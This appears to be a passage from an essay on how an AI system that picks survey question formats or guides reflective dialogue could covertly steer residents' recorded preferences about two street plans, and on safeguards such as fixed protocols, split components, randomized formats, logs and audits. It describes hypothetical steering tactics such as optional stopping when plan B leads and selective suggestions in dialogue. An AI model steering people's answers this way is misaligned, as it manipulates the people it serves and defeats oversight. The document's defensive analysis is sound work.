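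Persuasion works less well when people haven't agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One argued covertly against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that make people listen to an argument probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users have that conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had the real-world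 effects that experiments would suggest.

Covert steering by question format need not be weak just because the covert chatbot's effect was, because a system that picks formats can change the answers it records without changing what people think, as the chatbot had to. The share favoring the safer road program was 63 points lower in matching than in choice, though nobody had tried to persuade the participants. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 21 points, since it comes from a problem chosen to show the effect and from different people in each format.

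The persuasion experiment is still somewhat reassuring. The covert chatbot could act only when the policy came up, and an assistant that asks about preferences in passing may also get few chances to steer the answers, although a survey system gets a chance with every question.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Steering by question format is neither, because the resident who fills in a blank hears no argument and is told nothing false. She also doesn't see the question the system decided against. If a chatbot had talked her into plan B, she would know that she had changed her mind, and could change it back. Here she hasn't changed it, so she has no reason to suspect that the record would have favored plan A if the system had asked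 her to choose.

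## Safeguards against steering through question format

The simplest way to stop the city's system from steering answers is for the city to decide, before anyone answers, which formats to use, how to word the questions, whom to ask and how many answers to collect. Even if the system has learned exactly how formats shift answers, it can't use this to steer them because it never chooses the format.

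Fixing the number of answers in advance matters too. Suppose the city mixes choice and matching questions evenly, so that each answer favors plan A with probability 58.2%, and lets the system stop at any point and record whichever plan is ahead. A system that earned more from plan B could stop the first time B led. With no limit on the number of questions, the chance that B leads at some point is 0.418/0.582, or about 72%, even though most answers favor A.

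A fixed list of questions is less flexible than a system that picks its own, which can sometimes learn faster. A travel assistant can hardly use a fixed list, because nobody knows beforehand which questions it will need to ask. If the city uses only one format, that format's bias will also be in every answer, and the city won't be able to detect it.

### Separating the asker from the planner

A developer who wants adaptive questions can split the system in two so that no component both chooses the question format and benefits from the recorded answers. One component chooses the questions and receives no reward for the answers or the resulting plan. The other proposes plans and is rewarded for results, but cannot influence the questions.

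Kanwal and Tran make a similar distinction in their model of how AI systems change preferences. The system's learned policy determines its actions, while designers and institutions determine the "interaction structure", which includes how the system frames options and asks for input. But they also call for algorithms that plan actions and interaction structure together, which would return control over the questions to the system.

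Nobody seems to have tested such a split on question formats, and the developer could reintroduce the reward by selecting askers for their results. The city would be doing this if it tried several askers and kept the one whose data led to the best-reviewed plans. The split also doesn't prevent unintentional errors. The system that chose questions purely for information had no incentive to favor any particular answer, yet it asked only choice questions and became almost certain of A.

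A log of every question gives someone a chance to correct such problems later. It should include the wording, the format, the person, the time and the other questions the asker could have used. An auditor can check whether matching questions came up more often than they should have. The auditor also has to check whether the format depends on who is answering, because a system that asks each resident in the format where that resident favors B might still use both formats equally often. Logging takes little effort, but an assistant's log is a detailed record of someone's private wishes, and it is useless unless somebody reads it and has the power to act.

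### Assigning formats at random

A lottery can decide which resident gets which format. The system then can't match formats to people, and the city can measure the effect of the format, because the two groups of residents differ only by chance. The number of people it needs depends on how small an effect it wants to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the numbers are roughly:

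| Gap between the formats | Residents needed in each format |
|---|---|
| 41 percentage points, as in the city's example | 20 |
| 10 percentage points | 390 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,560 |

Designers who assign question formats at random still have to decide how much each format should count. Giving every format equal weight can put either plan first, depending on how the designer divides the formats. If one designer counts choice and matching as two formats, A gets 58.2% of the wins and the reward model ranks A first. Another designer might count four formats: choosing a plan, filling in A's convenience, filling in B's convenience and filling in B's safety. If the three matching questions all produce the same result, A gets 48% of the wins and the model ranks B first.

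The system can no longer steer the result, but the designer still can, perhaps without realizing it. The city can limit this by reporting results separately for each format. If it needs a single ranking, it should publish the mix of question formats and the reasons for it before anyone answers.

### Repeated questions and untouched formats

A disagreement between formats is hard to interpret without knowing how often people disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons of AI answers by giving one point for the same verdict and half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. By this measure, agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Agreement between annotators' ratings and their comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%.

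Judgments from the two formats agreed about as well as one person's judgments agreed with those of three others doing the same task. The comparison is a little unfair, because each format's result combined three people's judgments and should be steadier than one person's. A proper baseline would have equally large groups judge the same pairs twice in the same format.

Ghafouri and colleagues set out what a dataset needs for each kind of check:

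| What the check looks for | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|
| Answers with no opinion behind them | The same item again in a later session |
| Preferences that depend on wording | Equivalent items in different words |
| Low-effort answers | Options in random order |
| Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | Several items about the same value, and data on the annotators |

Running every check on every item would cost too much. One suggestion is to repeat only a small subset of items, but nobody yet knows how small it can be. No one has shown that filtering or weighting annotators by these checks produces a better reward model.

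A developer can also test a reward model against a format it was not trained on. If the city trains a model only on choices, the model will rank A first and agree with 78.6% of new choices but only 37.8% of matching answers. Random error in the matching answers could pull agreement down towards 50% but not below it, so agreement of 37.8% indicates a reversal. Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained model lost its lead in such a test. These tests need not be expensive, since Bansal's team paid about $1,000 for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings, covering 500 pairs of answers.

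A good average can hide reversals on a few moral questions among hundreds of easy ones, so developers should report the results by topic. The test also misses any bias that the formats share. If choosing and matching both exaggerate the importance of safety, both may lead to the same wrong plan. And if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the test, they have in effect trained it on the second format.

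### Acting when the formats disagree

Suppose the city has done all this and knows that residents' choices imply a weight of 0.7 on safety, while their matching answers imply 0.5. It could treat the disagreement as uncertainty and give the system the whole range from 0.5 to 0.7. If every weight in that range is equally likely, A has a 72% chance of being the better plan and leads by 0.4 points on average. A cautious system might instead compare the worst cases, in which residents lose 0.5 points of value if the city builds A and the lower weight is right, or 1.3 points if it builds B and the higher weight is right.

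Both calculations favor A, but they assume the two formats are equally credible. If the city thought the matching weight was three times as likely to be right as the choice weight, B would come out slightly ahead on average. Recording uncertainty lets the system act and shows everyone what the decision depends on, but someone still has to decide how much to trust each format.

Alternatively, the system could act only where the formats agree, which turns Bernheim and Rangel's criterion for welfare into a design rule. If two plans come out in the same order in every format, no mix of formats can reverse it, so neither the system nor the designer gains anything by changing the mix. The drawback is that the rule often gives no answer:

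| What people are comparing | Formats | Cases with no agreed winner |
|---|---|---|
| Street plans with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Choice and matching | 12% |
| The same plans, counting only pairs where one is safer and the other more convenient | Choice and matching | 24% |
| Bets in Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 1990 experiment | Choice and pricing | 49% |
| AI answers in Bansal and colleagues' data | Comparison and rating | 73% |

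The first two figures follow from the weights 0.7 and 0.5 and ignore random error. The last figure includes a lot of random error because different people did the two tasks. Also, 13 of the 73 points are pairs that tied in both formats, where either answer would do. Even so, a chatbot developer who followed the rule strictly would discard most of the data. The city might do worse than 24%, because planners rarely shortlist a plan if another is clearly better.

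Kanwal and Tran likewise expect that a system required to do at least as well as inaction by every standard would often do nothing. But if the city's present street scores 4 for safety and 4 for convenience, each plan beats it in both formats. The rule then excludes leaving the street alone, and the city could choose between the plans by a vote or even a lottery.

Requiring agreement across formats also allows steering, because a system could block a plan just by adding a question that people tend to answer differently. The city therefore has to fix the list of formats in advance here too. Acting on the average is probably reasonable for a trial with paint and movable barriers, but the city has more reason to wait for agreement before it demolishes anything.

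### Structured decision aids

The safeguards so far accept people's answers as given. If people form their preferences while answering, the city could also help them form better ones, so that their answers depend less on how the question is asked.

Economists have faced this problem for decades when estimating the monetary value of the environment. In contingent valuation, they ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a wetland. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues found that these amounts can conflict with people's choices between cleaner air and consumer goods.

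Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people have strong values about nature but don't hold them in the form of money. They describe an experiment in which people said how many times more or less serious a death from a given cause was than a standard loss to society, set at $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. For a death caused by alcohol, the average answers were 0.91 and 0.89, which imply losses of about $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.94. The groups largely agreed on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values depended almost entirely on the standard in the question.

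Gregory and colleagues propose breaking the judgment into parts, using multiattribute utility theory. An analyst first finds out which attributes matter to people and describes each option in those terms. People then weigh the attributes against one another, and the analyst combines the results. Gregory and colleagues cite research in which simple combinations of people's judgments of the parts accurately predicted the value of the whole, where that value was already known. When people judge a complicated option as a whole, they tend to use fewer of its features than they say they do.

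They would also ask how much an improvement is worth rather than what the person would pay. In one study, 35% of people refused to name a payment for cleaner air or said zero, even though they reported on other scales that they valued it strongly. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) likewise call for a "building code" for questions that help create the preferences they measure.

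All this is a good argument for decomposing hard questions, but it doesn't directly test whether doing so prevents steering. Decomposing a question also takes far longer than clicking on an answer, and it requires weights. People have to state those weights in some format, so the city would face the dispute between 0.7 and 0.5 again.

Whoever writes the list of attributes can also steer the answer. If the list contains safety and convenience, a resident who gives every item equal weight prefers B by an average score of 6.5 to 6. If the list splits safety into safety for pedestrians and safety for cyclists, and each plan keeps its original safety score on both, she prefers A by 7 to 6. Gregory and colleagues want to find out what matters to people before describing the options. That offers some protection, as long as the system that benefits from the result doesn't run the inquiry.

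### Showing people their own reversals

A resident who sees that her answers conflict can correct them herself. To test whether making conflicts easier to see reduces reversals, Ordóñez, Mellers and colleagues (1995), in *Are preference reversals reduced when made explicit?*, had people give two kinds of answer about each pair of gambles before moving on to the next. This reduced reversals only slightly.

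They then added a financial incentive by drawing one pair at random at the end. Anyone whose two answers agreed played the gamble they preferred, and the experimenter picked for everyone else. Systematic reversals disappeared for two of the three combinations of tasks but persisted, at a lower rate, between attractiveness ratings and selling prices. But in an earlier study, *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues found that reversals persisted even when people had a financial incentive to rank the gambles identically. Seeing both answers together probably makes it easier to act on such an incentive.

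But the incentive rewarded consistency, which people can achieve by copying their first answer into the second task, so it doesn't show which ranking they would have wanted on reflection. A questioner can also steer people by choosing which answer to present as the problem. This could happen easily, judging by the students who abandoned their reversals when an experimenter pressed them. Presenting the two answers in random order, and letting people stand by both, would reduce the risk.

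A developer can show people what a model has inferred from their answers and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model find ten attributes that might matter in a set of choices, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in movies. About 900 people then made 20 choices each. After each choice, some of them saw three inferences about their preferences and could keep each one, remove it, or move it along a five-step scale. The researchers used these corrections to adjust the model, then measured how well it predicted choices it had not seen.

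| | Keep or remove | Five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Movies | −0.7 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 could easily be due to chance. Yet people in that group clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one, even though it predicted their choices no better. A person's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes may also carry the biases of the language model that named them. A system that chooses which three inferences to display has some influence over what people think about.

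### Reflective dialogue

A person can review an inference in a few seconds or discuss it with a language model. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system for such discussions in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their main study, 21 students taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior. The students watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid where each of four agents owned an orchard, and explained in a few sentences whether it had acted respectfully.

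The system then guessed what each student was basing the judgments on and suggested other considerations. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a sample message. In it, the system guesses that the student judges respect by whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests considering instead whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The student responded and could revise earlier explanations. The system next asked about a case where it was uncertain, and a language model used the whole conversation to judge new behavior.

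A second study asked nine students how a self-driving car should act in moral dilemmas. The comparison system collected explanations without the reflective conversation.

| | With reflection | Without reflection | Average length of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behavior (21 students) | 68% accuracy | 59% | 16 minutes |
| Self-driving car (9 students) | 65% accuracy | 53% | 18 minutes |

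The gain of 9 points in the first study is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 13. The gain of 12 points in the second is less secure, with an interval from 4 to 27. Conversation also wasn't always the best use of people's time. For the car, a small model reached 79% after training on 30 labels from each student, which would take about seven minutes at the rate the students worked. For respect, the same approach reached only 59%.

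Another reason for caution is that some of the gain may come from predicting views that the system had helped to form. The students labeled the test cases after the dialogue, and interviews showed that the system's suggestions had led at least five of the 21 to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right, since a student who had never thought about garbage may be glad to be reminded of it.

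But a system that guides reflection can steer the result without a biased question format. If the city's system earned more from B, it could suggest considerations such as delivery times and parking, and leave out children walking to school. Every suggestion would be relevant, and the resident would finish with reasons she sincerely endorsed. She might then give the same answer in every format, in which case cross-format checks would not detect the steering.

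A dialogue that guides reflection needs much the same safeguards as the questions. The component that guides it should receive no reward that depends on the outcome, and people on both sides should write the list of considerations. Comparing participants with a control group who read a plain leaflet would show how far the dialogue moves people. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting people's reasons. Having people write these down before the dialogue begins would make its influence easier to see.

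### Asking people how they want to be influenced

People accept some influences on their preferences and object to others. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system should learn its users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and want to like them. People also care how their preferences change. A resident might welcome accident figures that make her value safety more, but object to a question the system picked because it would make her favor B.

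Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that can predict how a recommendation would change a user should ask for consent first. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The rule would forbid shifts that the person hasn't accepted, though question formats could still shift answers. They did not test the proposal, and constant requests for consent would be tiresome. They also point out that a system could first change a user's meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) and then obtain consent to the rest, though nobody knows how easy that would be.

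Getting people's consent to a question format is particularly awkward. The city could tell a resident that people who choose tend to favor safety and people who match tend to favor convenience, then ask which format she would like. If she already favors a plan, she will pick the format that suits it, and otherwise she has little basis for deciding. The request for consent also has a format, which could influence her answer.

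Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence that doesn't depend on consent. Write θₜ for a person's preferences at time t, π for what the system does and π₀ for a baseline, such as minimal contact or, in education, a human tutor. The influence at time t is

Δ(t) = distance between the average θₜ under π and the average θₜ under π₀.

They cap Δ(t) at each step and in total over the whole interaction. The city could require that support for A among residents who used the dialogue be within 5 percentage points of support among those who read the leaflet. Checking this reliably would take about 1,560 people in each group, and the city would have to choose a format for asking them. Comparing group averages would also miss a dialogue that pushed half of the residents towards A and the other half towards B.

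### A protocol for the two street plans

These safeguards work better together, because each leaves someone with power that another can check. For the question of whether to build plan A or plan B, the city could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Publish the wording, both formats, the number of residents and the rule for acting on the results | City council |
| Draw the residents and assign formats by lottery | A survey office with no stake in either plan |
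| Collect the answers, and repeat some questions two weeks later | The survey office |
| List considerations for the follow-up sessions | Two panels of residents, one favoring each plan |
| Decide which of their conflicting answers to stand by, if either | The residents themselves |
| Suggest other plans, using the results but without contacting residents | The planning system |
| Inspect the log and test the results in a third format | An outside auditor |
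| Make the final decision | City council |

Suppose the survey office asks 800 residents, half in each format. About 314 of the 400 who choose favor A, compared with about 151 of the 400 who match. The office also asks 100 people from each group again in the same format, and their overall support for each plan stays about the same. The gap between the formats is therefore unlikely to result from chance or a general change of mind.

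The council had published a rule that it would build any plan that led in both formats, and hold follow-up sessions otherwise. For these sessions, the office invites 400 other residents, who answer in both formats. Those whose answers conflict see the two answers side by side, along with both panels' lists. A lottery decides which answer and which list come first. Residents can change either answer or keep both. The council has promised to build a plan if at least 60% of the people at the sessions end up backing it, whichever answer came first.

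If 66% back A when their choice comes first and 63% back it when their matching answer comes first, the council builds A. If the second figure is 47%, the council has to vote, and it says publicly that the survey did not decide between the plans. Either way, the planning system stores both weights and the questions behind them. For the next street, it can identify which rankings depend on the format and search for plans that rank first under both weights.

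A developer couldn't do this for every label but could for a sample of value-laden questions. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a travel assistant would need much less. It could save each question with its answer, and let the user see and correct what it has inferred. Before an expensive booking, it could ask about price and quiet in a second way. If her answers conflicted, it could show her both hotels and let her decide.
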